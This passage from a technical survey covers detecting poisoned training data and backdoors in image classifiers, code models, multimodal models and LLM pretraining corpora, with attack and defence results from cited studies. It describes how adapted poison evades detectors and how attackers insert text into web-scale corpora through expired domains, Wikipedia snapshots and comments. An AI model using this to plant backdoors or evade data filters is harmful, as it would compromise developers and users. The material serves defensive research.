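4. Compare the two fits with a likelihood-ratio statistic.

Measuring distance relative to S has the same effect as whitening. SCAn gets the normal variation from a clean sample, while SPECTRE estimates it from poisoned data.

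The statistic is twice the increase in log-likelihood from using two groups instead of one. For Gaussian groups with the same covariance, it is

J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μ_j)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_j)]

The sum runs over the examples in the class, and μ_j is the centre of each example's group.

BIC uses the same increase in log-likelihood and charges ½ log n per parameter, so with k extra parameters it prefers two components when

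J > k log n

AIC would select two components when J > 2k. Sharing the covariance S keeps k, the number of extra parameters, small. With representations of 512 numbers, the second component adds only the 512 parameters of its centre, compared with about 132,000 if it had its own covariance. For a class of 5,000 clean and 150 poisoned examples, the BIC threshold is about 4,400. If the groups match the poison exactly, J is nε(1 − ε)D², where D is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The poison's centre would therefore have to lie about 5.5 standard deviations from the clean centre for BIC to select two components. These figures leave out the mixing weights, as SCAn's statistic does.

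SCAn sets its threshold differently. For regular models, Wilks' theorem says that J should average k when the second group is unnecessary. Tang and colleagues cite this theorem, but mixtures are not regular, and assigning every example to the nearer centre increases J even in a clean class. Splitting 5,000 draws from a single Gaussian in half gives a J of about 3,200, not 512. SCAn's final step avoids much of this problem by comparing each class with the others:

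J* = |J − median J| ÷ (1.4826 × median absolute deviation of J)

SCAn flags a class if J* is above 7.39. Tang and colleagues first rescale J using k, but k cancels out of the final formula. BIC compares the improvement in fit with a penalty for the extra parameters, while SCAn compares it with the improvement in other classes. If every class contains natural subgroups, BIC may choose two components for all of them, but SCAn would flag only a class whose fit improves by an unusually large amount.

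This comparison requires several classes, most of them clean. With only two classes, such as spam and legitimate email, J* is always 0.67, so SCAn cannot flag either class. On a dataset with 43 classes of traffic sign, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes when the attacker targeted eight or more classes, although a larger clean sample helped.

SCAn can be run without knowing the poison rate. Its clean sample can be as small as 0.3% of the training set, and the method still worked when up to 17% of that sample was poisoned. Tang and colleagues tested it on a backdoor whose trigger works only on pictures from a particular class. The network then has to use the rest of the picture as well as the trigger, so poisoned representations are closer to clean ones. On traffic signs, at thresholds that caught 95% of the poisoned classes, activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of the clean classes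 and SCAn flagged 0.15%. The poison in this test made up 2% of the whole training set, which is a large share of one class among 43.

### Attacks on latent separability

Some poison is hard to separate even when it is common. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of spectral signatures on 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned. The trigger did not appear in the training data. The method was given the class to examine and set to flag 135 pictures. For most pairs of classes it found no poison, although 135 random picks would have included about 17 poisoned pictures. *WaNet* (2021) reports a similar failure with 1,172 poisoned pictures and 5,000 clean ones, using triggers that slightly warp the whole picture.

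An attacker who controls training can make the poisoned group harder to find. In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019), Tan and Shokri trained networks to make the distributions of clean and poisoned representations converge. In the contamination model, this makes P and Q nearly the same in the representation, so they are hard to separate by any method. The attack requires control of the network's training objective, which someone who can only add training examples does not have.

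Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, showed that changing the data alone can be enough. They designed poison that discourages the network from relying only on the trigger, and compared it with ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 mislabelled or otherwise harmful pictures, 0.3% of the training set. The table gives the share of these pictures that each method removed, averaged over three runs.

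| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.9% | 100% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Faint picture over the whole image | 89.0% | 0% | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Patch with correct labels | 93.6% | 33.3% | 94.4% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Trigger that works on one class | 96.5% | 33.1% | 62.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint picture, adapted to evade detection | 76.5% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% |
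| Patch, adapted to evade detection | 97.5% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

The averages near one-third and two-thirds suggest that clustering and SCAn often find either nearly all the poison in a run or none. Both decide whether a class is poisoned before removing anything. Spectral signatures always remove a fixed number of pictures, which explains why they found a little of the adapted poison. They also removed 4.5% of the clean data in those tests, so they did only slightly better than random deletion.

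SPECTRE performed well against every ordinary attack but failed against both adapted ones, which still succeeded 69% and 95% of the time after filtering and retraining. The low poison rate does not explain these failures, because SPECTRE removed 84% of the poison from the ordinary faint-picture attack when only 50 pictures were poisoned.

The adapted attacks became much easier to detect as the number of harmful pictures approached 1,000, probably because the network then learned a strong signal for the trigger anyway. Qi and colleagues also found that a linear classifier trained with labels marking the poisoned pictures could still partly separate the groups. The representations therefore contained some evidence of the attack, but defenders without those labels could not find it with any of the four methods.

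### Backdoors and natural features

A better clustering method might find the remaining difference, but it would still have to decide which groups are malicious. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that this is impossible without an assumption about the data or the attack. When they pasted hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels, the trained network became more likely to classify other pictures containing a hat as cats. A data set in which many cats happened to wear hats could have the same effect. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a network trained on the unaltered ImageNet data classify the picture as a tennis ball, so a feature can act as a trigger even if nobody planted it.

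Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the network's average output in favour of the given label, on examples with a certain feature, when the training set contains k other examples with it. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

strength = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A working backdoor must be strong at some value of k, because the poison raises the network's output from low to high. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a natural feature stronger than the backdoor would itself make a better backdoor, so a defence has no reason to prefer the weaker feature.

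This reply is less convincing if the defender wants to keep legitimate data. Khaddaj and colleagues themselves give pictures of a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because adding a few more quickly improves accuracy on that breed. Removing these pictures would not protect against poisoning and would make the classifier worse at recognising the breed.

To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and measured how each training picture affected the output for every other. They then searched for groups of pictures that strongly supported one another's classification. In eight tests, they removed the highest-scoring 10% of the data, or 20% in one case, and retrained. The new networks correctly classified at least 83% of pictures carrying the trigger, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

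The older methods did much worse in some of these tests. With 1.5% of the training set poisoned and mislabelled, a network trained without a defence classified 20% of the triggered pictures correctly. Activation clustering and SPECTRE left that figure at 20%, and spectral signatures raised it to 31%. SPECTRE had removed nearly all the poison from the ordinary attacks in Qi and colleagues' tests, so its performance evidently depends on the network and the attack as well as the poison rate. Spectral signatures did better against correctly labelled poison. In one such test at a 5% poison rate, they raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 42% to 86%.

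The strongest-feature assumption can fail when there is too much poison. In one test with 5% poison, half of the poisoned pictures were already enough to teach the network the trigger fully, so adding another poisoned picture had no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. The estimated strength separated poisoned from clean pictures with an AUC of only 61%. Training the networks on random 30% subsets instead of halves raised the AUC to 99%.

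*TraceGuard* uses less computation to defend against adaptive attacks. Its filter uses image and text encoders trained in advance on other data, so the poison cannot change the representations that the filter examines. For each picture, one of its measures finds the most similar pictures and calculates how similar their captions are to that picture's caption. A phrase that an attacker attaches to many unrelated pictures tends to lower this similarity, even when each caption looks plausible. Li and colleagues found that, after filtering and training, the attack measure was at most 1% in 13 of their 19 set-ups. But some attacks designed with full knowledge of the filter still got past it, and the filter also removed clean examples from data sets that contained no poison.

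### Tests on code models

Most of the tests above used image classifiers with at most a few dozen classes, but *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models trained on computer code. Every attack it tested could reach a success rate of 100%, even at a poison rate of 1%. If the poison is that rare within its class, Tran and colleagues' condition requires it to lie 24 standard deviations from the clean examples, so a wide range of effective attacks may fall outside the guarantee.

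Models that write code present another difficulty, because their training examples have no class labels. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) tested the method on CodeT5, a transformer like those behind current language models. It represented each example by 768 numbers from the last hidden layer and analysed all the examples together. The main direction of variation may then separate long programs from short ones, or one programming task from another, so the study scored examples along several leading directions. This makes it more likely that the poison's direction is included, but also that unusual clean programs get high scores.

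## Fitting mixtures to training signals and deciding how much to remove

A network's representation of one example contains hundreds of numbers, and a defender who looks for groups in them usually needs class labels and a choice of directions. It is simpler to record one number per example, during training or just after it, and look for two groups in those numbers. This discards most of the information but makes the mixture model very small. Two Gaussians on a line have five parameters, compared with about 38,000 for the spam filter's two word distributions.

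### Mixtures over the training loss

The oldest such signal is the training loss, first used in research on accidental labelling mistakes. Networks take longer to learn random labels than correct ones, so mislabelled examples have higher losses early in training. *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (2019) fitted a mixture of two beta distributions to the losses, because beta distributions can match the skewed shape of the losses. *DivideMix* (2020) fitted two Gaussians with EM and took the probability that an example came from the lower-loss component as the probability that its label was correct. Once a network has memorised a wrong label, the example's loss is low and the label looks correct. DivideMix therefore trained two networks and used the losses of each to select data for the other.

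High loss can also mean that an example is difficult. *Manifold DivideMix* (2023) points out that clean examples from hard classes often have high losses, so selecting low-loss examples favours easy classes. *Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data* (2026) adds a third Gaussian, between the other two, for images that are correctly labelled but hard to learn.

Backdoored examples tend to have low losses early in training, because the trigger is such an easy clue that the network usually learns them first. Anti-backdoor learning, a method from 2021, treats the examples with the lowest early losses as suspicious. Pan, Zeng and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 in *ASSET* (2023). It found 93% of the poison when the trigger was a faint picture over the whole image, 85% when it was a patch and 28% when it was a slight warp. It found none of the 25 poisoned pictures in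 a clean-label attack called Narcissus, whose trigger imitates the natural features of the target class, so the network does not learn it unusually fast.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that some clean examples end training with losses as low as those of the poison. To separate the two, its method strengthens the backdoor by training the model further on the low-loss examples and raising the loss on the others. Most of the examples with the lowest losses are then poisoned.

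The defender still has to know whether to remove the high-loss or the low-loss examples. Discarding high-loss examples removes label flips but keeps most backdoors. If the set has no backdoor, discarding low-loss examples removes the most clearly clean data.

### Believe Your Eyes

Other signals relate more directly to what a trigger does. In *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied language models that also accept images. Some companies fine-tune such models on data that customers upload, so an attacker can add pictures that contain a small patch and are all paired with the same answer. When a model begins its answer, it gives each part of the picture a share of its attention, which determines how much that part influences the next word. Rong and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on poisoned data, this attention concentrates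 on the patch.

Their method, Believe Your Eyes, has six steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the untrusted data.
2. For every training example and every layer of the model, record how the first step of the answer distributes its attention over the picture, averaged over the layer's attention heads.
3. Compute the entropy of that distribution, which is low when the attention is concentrated.
4. Fit a mixture of two Gaussians to each layer's entropies, and keep only the layers where the two components are well separated.
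5. Average each example's entropy over those layers, fit two Gaussians to the averages, and discard the examples in the lower group.
6. Fine-tune the original model again on the remaining data.

If A_t is the share of attention on part t of the picture, the entropy is

H = −Σ A_t log A_t

One of the models divides each picture into 576 parts. Attention spread evenly over all of them has an entropy of log 576, or 6.36. If half of the attention falls on one part and the rest is spread evenly over the others, the entropy drops to 3.87.

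Step 4 uses a separation index, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two Gaussians and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations:

separation index = |μ₁ − μ₂| ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Suppose that in one layer the two groups have means of 5.5 and 4.2 and standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4. The denominator is √(0.09 + 0.16), or 0.5, so the index is 1.3 ÷ 0.5 = 2.6. In another layer, the standard deviations are the same but the means are 5.5 and 4.9, which gives an index of 1.2. Rong and colleagues keep layers with an index of at least 2, so they would use only the first layer.

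The experiments tested the method on two models, LLaVA and InternVL, with four data sets. The trigger was a small black square in the middle of the picture, and the poison rate was 10%. The paper reports precision rather than FPR, but the FPR can be calculated from the precision, the TPR and the poison rate.

| Model and data | TPR | FPR | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
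| LLaVA, science questions | 94.7% | 0.13% | 97.3% | 0.05% |
| LLaVA, diagrams | 86.4% | 0.01% | 87.9% | 0% |
| LLaVA, photo captions | 80.3% | 0.39% | 82.8% | 1.4% |
| LLaVA, satellite images | 99.4% | 0.02% | 99.9% | 0% |
| InternVL, science questions | 97.9% | 0.89% | 97.1% | 9.0% |
| InternVL, diagrams | 91.0% | 0.11% | 92.1% | 6.9% |
| InternVL, photo captions | 82.0% | 0.41% | 76.6% | 12.4% |
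| InternVL, satellite images | 99.8% | 0.10% | 99.8% | 7.2% |

Performance on ordinary inputs stayed within three points of the unfiltered model's in every test. The number of poisoned examples left behind does not explain the remaining attack success. InternVL, trained on satellite images with about two poisoned examples left, still gave the planted answer 7% of the time, while LLaVA, trained on diagrams with about 136 left, never gave it. Rong and colleagues do not explain the difference between the models.

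The separation comes mainly from the attention signal. When Rong and colleagues replaced the final mixture with 2-means clustering, the results barely changed on most data sets. A fixed entropy threshold did much worse, because the normal range of entropies differs between models and data sets.

The choice of layers matters more. On the science questions, using every layer cut precision from 98.8% to 48.1%. With a threshold of 3, no layer qualified. Rong and colleagues chose a threshold of 2 partly because it gave the best results on data where they knew which examples were poisoned, a check that a real defender could not repeat.

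The method suits patches because a patch concentrates the model's attention on one small area. Moving the patch around the image made little difference. Spreading several patches over the image reduced the TPR on the science questions from 94.7% to 88.6% and raised the FPR from 0.13% to about 2.6%. A trigger with no particular location, such as a faint pattern over the whole image or a word in the question, may not concentrate the attention. Rong and colleagues exclude invisible triggers that an attacker must optimise using the model's gradients, which customers of a fine-tuning service cannot see. But they did not test laying a faint picture over an image, which requires no gradients. Legitimate questions about one small object could also concentrate the attention and cause false alarms.

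### One group or two

A two-component mixture always returns two groups, even for clean data. Believe Your Eyes partly guards against this by requiring at least one layer with an index of 2 or more. The margin may be small, since cutting a single Gaussian in half at its mean gives two groups with an index of 1.87. EM would normally fit overlapping components with a lower index to such data, but real entropies may not be Gaussian. Rong and colleagues report results only for poisoned data, so it is unclear how often a clean data set would reach the threshold of 2.

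BIC offers a more formal test. In the spam filter, the penalty for a second component made small attacks almost undetectable. With one number per example, the penalty is much smaller. A second Gaussian adds three parameters, so for 10,000 examples the penalty is 3 × ½ log 10,000, or about 14 nats. If clean values follow a Gaussian, ten poisoned examples at six standard deviations from the mean improve the fit by about 100 nats. Ten examples at three standard deviations would not improve it enough to outweigh the penalty.

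BIC's penalty is so low that an average improvement of 0.0014 nats per example is enough to justify the second component, and almost any departure from a Gaussian shape provides that. Losses are skewed and often have several peaks, so BIC would probably choose two or more components even for most clean data sets, as it did for clean email.

*TCAP* (2026), which also screens fine-tuning data by the model's attention, lets the number of components vary because the peak from rare poison can be too small for a two-component fit to pick out. It fits between one and five Gaussians, chooses the number with an information criterion and treats a minority group of components as the possible backdoor. *BadLabel* (2023) instead measures how quickly a mixture fit converges, taking slow convergence as a sign that clean and mislabelled losses overlap too much to separate. Slow convergence can give a defender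 reason to distrust the split, but it does not establish that any labels are wrong.

### Fixed removal budgets

Many defenders remove a fixed share of the data, as spectral signatures do, rather than estimate how much is poisoned. Even if every poisoned example ranks as more suspicious than every clean one, the share has to match the poison rate. Removing 5% of the data leaves three-quarters of the poison if the poison rate is 20%, and discards nearly 5% of the clean data if the rate is 0.3%.

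A fixed budget can also make a filter look more successful than it is. Jhuma and Faisal (2025), in *From Theory to Practice*, altered labelled tweets that a language model receives as examples in its prompt, then flagged those with the top 2% of spectral scores. The filter flagged 873 of 50,285 tweets. They present this as an effective defence but report no detection rate, and the number flagged follows mostly from the 2% setting. For each tweet, their procedure chose at random among two kinds of alteration and no alteration, so altered tweets probably far outnumbered the 873 flagged.

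An adaptive cut-off uses the data to determine how much to remove. *GradSentry* (2026), for example, computes one number from each fine-tuning example's gradient and sets a threshold for each data set from the distribution of those numbers.

### ASSET's cut-off

Pan and colleagues' method, ASSET, pushes the clean and poisoned examples apart, then sets a cutoff between them. It needs a small trusted sample (they used 1,000 clean, unlabeled images), so it does not apply to embedded poisoning in the strict sense.

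The defender trains a detector network by alternately lowering a loss on the trusted pictures and raising a loss on pictures from the training set. The two steps roughly cancel for clean training pictures, because these resemble the trusted ones, but not for poisoned pictures, which end up with a high loss.

If poison is rare, most batches of training pictures contain too little of it for this to work, so ASSET trains a small additional network to distinguish each batch from the trusted pictures. It then applies the second step only to the pictures that this network scores as most suspicious.

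The defender then has one loss per example and could fit two Gaussians to the list. Pan and colleagues found that when poison is rare, such a fit tends to split the clean examples in two, because their losses have several peaks and there are far more of them. ASSET instead assumes that less than half of the data is poison and works as follows:

1. Set aside the half of the examples with the highest losses.
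2. Fit one Gaussian to the other half.
3. Flag every high-loss example at which the density of that Gaussian is below one in a million.

The cut-off is less cautious than its distance from the fitted mean suggests, because the fit uses the lower half of the losses, which has a lower mean and a smaller spread than the whole. If the fitted standard deviation is 1, the cut-off lies 5.1 standard deviations above the fitted mean. But if all the clean losses followed a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, it would lie only 2.3 standard deviations above their true mean and would flag about 1% of them. The reported FPRs on CIFAR-10 were of this order for six of the seven attacks, at below 0.8%, but reached 8.1% for the other, which warped the images. The TPR was at least 90.7% for all seven.

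ASSET was the only one of eight methods to find most of the Narcissus poison. It flagged 23 of the 25 poisoned images, along with about 170 clean ones, and the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 9.7%, which is about chance for ten classes.

The cut-off also worked with very different amounts of poison. The next table shows how many poisoned pictures were left in the training set after an attack with a patch trigger. The removal figures imply that Pan and colleagues gave spectral signatures the true poison rate, an advantage a real defender would not have.

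| Poison rate | Poisoned pictures | Left by spectral signatures | Left by early loss | Left by ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 25 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| 1% | 500 | 37 | 32 | 17 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 109 | 365 | 13 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 817 | 4,590 | 7 |
| 50% | 25,000 | 7,963 | 1,944 | 4 |

An attacker who knows the detector can hide more poisoned pictures from it. Pan and colleagues adjusted each poisoned picture to lower its loss under a trained copy of the detector. The TPR against the patch attack fell from 99.5% to 60.6%, and the attack still succeeded 58% of the time after filtering. Training the classifier to unlearn the flagged pictures cut the attack's success rate to 3%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 94.5% to 89.4%. The same adjustment weakened some of the other attacks. When the attacker did not know the defender's network architecture, the TPR stayed above 83%.

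### TraceGuard

TraceGuard, the filter for image-text data by Li and colleagues, needs neither a trusted sample nor a trained victim model. From its pre-trained encoders, it computes six features of each example:

- **Image-to-text support:** how similar the example's text is to the texts of the ten most similar images
- **Text-to-image support:** how similar its image is to the images of the ten most similar texts
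- **Neighbour disagreement:** how much the result changes when one moves from the example to similar images and then to similar texts, rather than in the opposite order
- **Support gap:** how much closer the example is to its neighbours in one medium than in the other
- **Phrase frequency:** the share of the data set that contains the example's most common phrase
- **Erasure gain:** how much the image-to-text support rises when one deletes a phrase from the text

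No single feature works for every attack. In one comparison, phrase frequency detected all of the poison from one attack at an FPR of 5%, but only 2% of the poison from another. TraceGuard therefore combines the features into five rankings and counts how many place an example in their top 10%. A clean example can be unusual in one respect, so a high count is stronger evidence of poisoning than a high position in a single ranking.

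The same counts determine how much to remove. TraceGuard chooses one ranking as a base and tries removing its top 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and so on, up to 70%. For each fraction p, it calculates the contrast c, which is the average count inside the removed group minus the average count outside it. Among the fractions with a contrast of at least 1, it picks the one with the highest value of

p × (c − 2)

Suppose the contrast is 3.5 for the top 5%, 3.0 for the top 10% and 2.2 for the top 20%. The scores are 0.075, 0.10 and 0.04, so TraceGuard provisionally selects the top 10%.

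This formula cannot favour very large removals. Each of the five rankings has 10% of the data in its top tenth, so the count averages 0.5 over the whole data set, and the contrast can exceed 2 only for fractions below 25%. Larger removals have to come from a further step, which looks for phrases common in the selected group but rare elsewhere and can replace the group with every example that contains them. If there are no such phrases, TraceGuard looks for a sudden drop in the feature values. This step often matters more than the initial cut. For the MP-Nav attack, it raised the TPR from 5% to 100% and lowered the FPR from 20.1% to 4.4%.

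Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. It removed at least 90% of the poison in every configuration, while the share of clean data removed ranged from zero to 16.2%. The competing filter that removed the most poison on average removed 46.9% of it, along with 23.0% of the clean data. When Li and colleagues replaced TraceGuard's adaptive rule with a fixed removal of 5%, five of the attacks succeeded 59% to 100% of the time, compared with at most 3.2% under the full method.

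Removing more than 90% of the poison did not always stop an attack. After TraceGuard removed 91.3% of one attack's poison, the attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 93.1% before filtering. In a separate run, removing every poisoned example reduced the same attack's success rate to 1.6%.

The averages also depend heavily on the encoders. Li and colleagues repeated the detection tests with the same settings but four other pairs of image and text encoders, which gave average TPRs of 72%, 67%, 63% and 28% over the 19 attacks. The settings may therefore suit the default encoders particularly well, and a defender without known poison to test on could not tell which encoders to use.

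#### Rare poison and informed attackers

The poison rate alone does not predict when TraceGuard will fail. In the main tests, it found all the poison from the BadCLIP++ attack at a poison rate of about 0.3%, inferred from the removal figures. When Li and colleagues drew new data sets for the same attack with different poison rates, TraceGuard found none of the poison at any of the four non-zero rates below 5%, although it removed 10% of the data each time. At 20%, it again found all the poison and cut the attack success rate from 99.2% to 4.0%. Li and colleagues do not explain why the filter failed at the low rates after succeeding at about 0.3%.

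For attackers who know how TraceGuard works, Li and colleagues tried varying the wording of the planted text, altering the images, or both. The outcome depended on the attack:

| Attack and adaptation | TPR | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, original | 100% | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++, four wordings | 100% | 87.3% | 9.0% |
| BadCLIP++, four wordings and altered images | 1% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
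| Text-guided backdoor, original | 100% | 26.5% | 1.6% |
| Text-guided backdoor, two wordings | 12.7% | 33.9% | 16.5% |

With BadCLIP++, the attacker could hide the poison only by making it nearly useless. This supports TraceGuard's reasoning that poison must leave a shared pattern to work. The text-guided backdoor, which uses an ordinary word as part of its trigger, is a counterexample. Just two alternative wordings hid most of its poison without weakening the attack, although its success rate varied widely between training runs.

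#### Data without poison

TraceGuard always removes some data, even when none is poisoned. If no fraction has enough contrast, it provisionally selects the top 1%. When Li and colleagues applied it to three poison-free data sets, each from a single source, it discarded 5%, 10% and 5% of the data. It discarded 20% of a clean mixture of four sources in equal parts.

In the mixed dataset, TraceGuard removed 41% of the examples from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, but only 6% of those from the validation set of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. When CC3M was the only source, it removed just 5% of the examples. The filter evidently responded to differences in how the sources pair images with text, and large training sets nearly always combine several sources. A defender who used the fraction removed to estimate the poison rate would conclude that a fifth of this clean data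 was poisoned.

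## Screening web-scale pretraining text

Pretraining text for a language model comes from far more sources than the four in TraceGuard's mixed data set. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in billions or trillions of words. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers run these pages through a curation pipeline that extracts the main text, identifies the language, applies quality rules and removes near-duplicates. Poisoned text must also get past these filters, although they are meant to improve quality.

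### How outsiders' text gets in

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways to poison a dataset. The first exploits image collections that are only lists of web addresses. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put up different pictures. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. In a simulation, replacing 1,000 images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The second exploits Wikipedia's periodic snapshots. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it even if an editor soon reverses the change. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles.

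They looked for signs that anyone had already poisoned two of the image collections through expired domains, and found none. They also proposed that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of each file so that users can tell if it has changed. The maintainers of six of the ten affected collections did so. This simple fix needs no statistics, but it can't help if a file was already poisoned when the maintainer first collected it.

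Attackers can add text to ordinary web pages by posting public comments. Graf and colleagues simulated this on archived pages, using the filters for the open corpus Dolma 3. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives an inclusion rate of about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages. The number of pages needed may be higher, because some sites block automated comments in ways that an archived page does not reveal.

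### Campaigns in 2025 and 2026

People now seed the web with text meant for AI systems, but it is much harder to show that this text has changed a trained model. The largest documented source may be the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish posts from Russian state media and Telegram channels. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) counted more than 15 million articles on 88 sites in 47 languages. NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated disinformation from Russian propaganda sites (Maxwell, 2025, *Russia Is ‘Grooming’ Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*).

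A chatbot can repeat a claim from its training data or from a web search it has just run. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, examined 18,263 answers from AI search assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers but only 4.0% of Latvian ones. The study attributes the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources, which filtering the training data would not change. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group that reportedly got a search engine's AI summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. That result may also have come from retrieval rather than training data.

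Other campaigns target training itself. In January 2026, Landymore's *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* reported the launch of Poison Fountain, a service that gives website owners an endless stream of faulty text and code to feed to AI companies' crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 14 documents from Poison Fountain in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026. It also found 495 documents from Nepenthes and 55 from a blogger's home-made program, both of which are "tarpits" that trap crawlers in a maze of generated pages.

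They also searched part of FineWeb, a released pretraining corpus. The two Common Crawl crawls they searched contained 36 Nepenthes pages, and one of these was among the 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls. This matches their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, which kept 3% of such pages. It shows that text from these tools can get into a training set, though one page of nonsense will not harm a model.

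### Two hundred and fifty documents

An attacker may need only a small number of poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

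Souly and colleagues tested for the backdoor by measuring how much less predictable the models' output became when the trigger was added. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and at none with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Training the largest model on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest did not protect it from the backdoor.

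In a smaller experiment, they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. They found the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples when they fine-tuned pretrained models.

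The figure of 250 is for one simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test models above 13 billion parameters, and they did not pass the poisoned documents through any filters. Nor did they test whether a pretraining backdoor survives realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Two later studies suggest that post-training and more complex behaviour can make an attack harder:

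- *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports attack success after post-training for backdoors in models that act as agents. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the attack succeeded on 20% of prompts when the model had 32 attempts at each. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. Each result comes from a single training run.
- In Graf and colleagues' experiment with rival companies, a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did when 0.1% of its training tokens were poison. After instruction tuning on clean data, the difference was 2.6 points.

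### How the damage scales

Poison can also make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained language models at different poison rates and compared each with a matching clean model. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. The exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

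This is surprising, because the contamination model normally gives an exponent of 2. If the training loss is a smooth function of the parameters, a small share ε of poison moves the best parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so this shift raises it only in proportion to ε². A poison rate ten times lower would then make the increase in clean loss about a hundred times smaller.

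Halder and colleagues show how heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information, can change the exponent. In their simplified regression model, each example provides information about one parameter, and the chance that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q). The learner caps the influence of large examples. A higher cap preserves more information from the clean data but also gives the poison more influence. With the best cap, the exponent depends on how much data there is per parameter:

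- With a fixed number of examples per parameter, a = q/(q + 2).
- With ample data for every parameter, a = 2 − 2/q.

For q = 2, the exponents are ½ and 1, so cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 would cut the damage by a factor of 10 or 100, compared with 10,000 in the smooth case. When data are scarce, there are too few clean examples to outweigh a poisoned one, so lowering the poison rate reduces the number of damaged parameters but does little for those still affected. Something similar may explain Souly and colleagues' result. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counter the planted behaviour.

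The exact results apply only to the simplified model. Halder and colleagues connect them to language models by hypothesizing that limited training time acts like the cap. They also used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do, so their power law can't predict the effect of 250 documents in a corpus of hundreds of millions.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a corpus contains 300 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. It would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 3 million clean ones:

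precision = 225 ÷ 3,000,225 = 0.0075%

An investigator would have to read about 13,000 flagged documents to find each poisoned one. The false positive rate would have to be below one in a million for even half of the flagged documents to be poisoned.

A developer who could spare 1% of the clean text might delete everything the detector flagged. That would leave 25 poisoned documents. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, even 100 were too few for the attack to succeed, so the detector would probably work against this particular attack.

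But the backdoor depends on how many poisoned documents remain, and an attacker who expects to lose 90% of them can start with ten times as many. To have 250 left, the attacker needs 250 ÷ (1 − TPR). The last column below uses Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate for comments and assumes that the detector runs after the ordinary filters.

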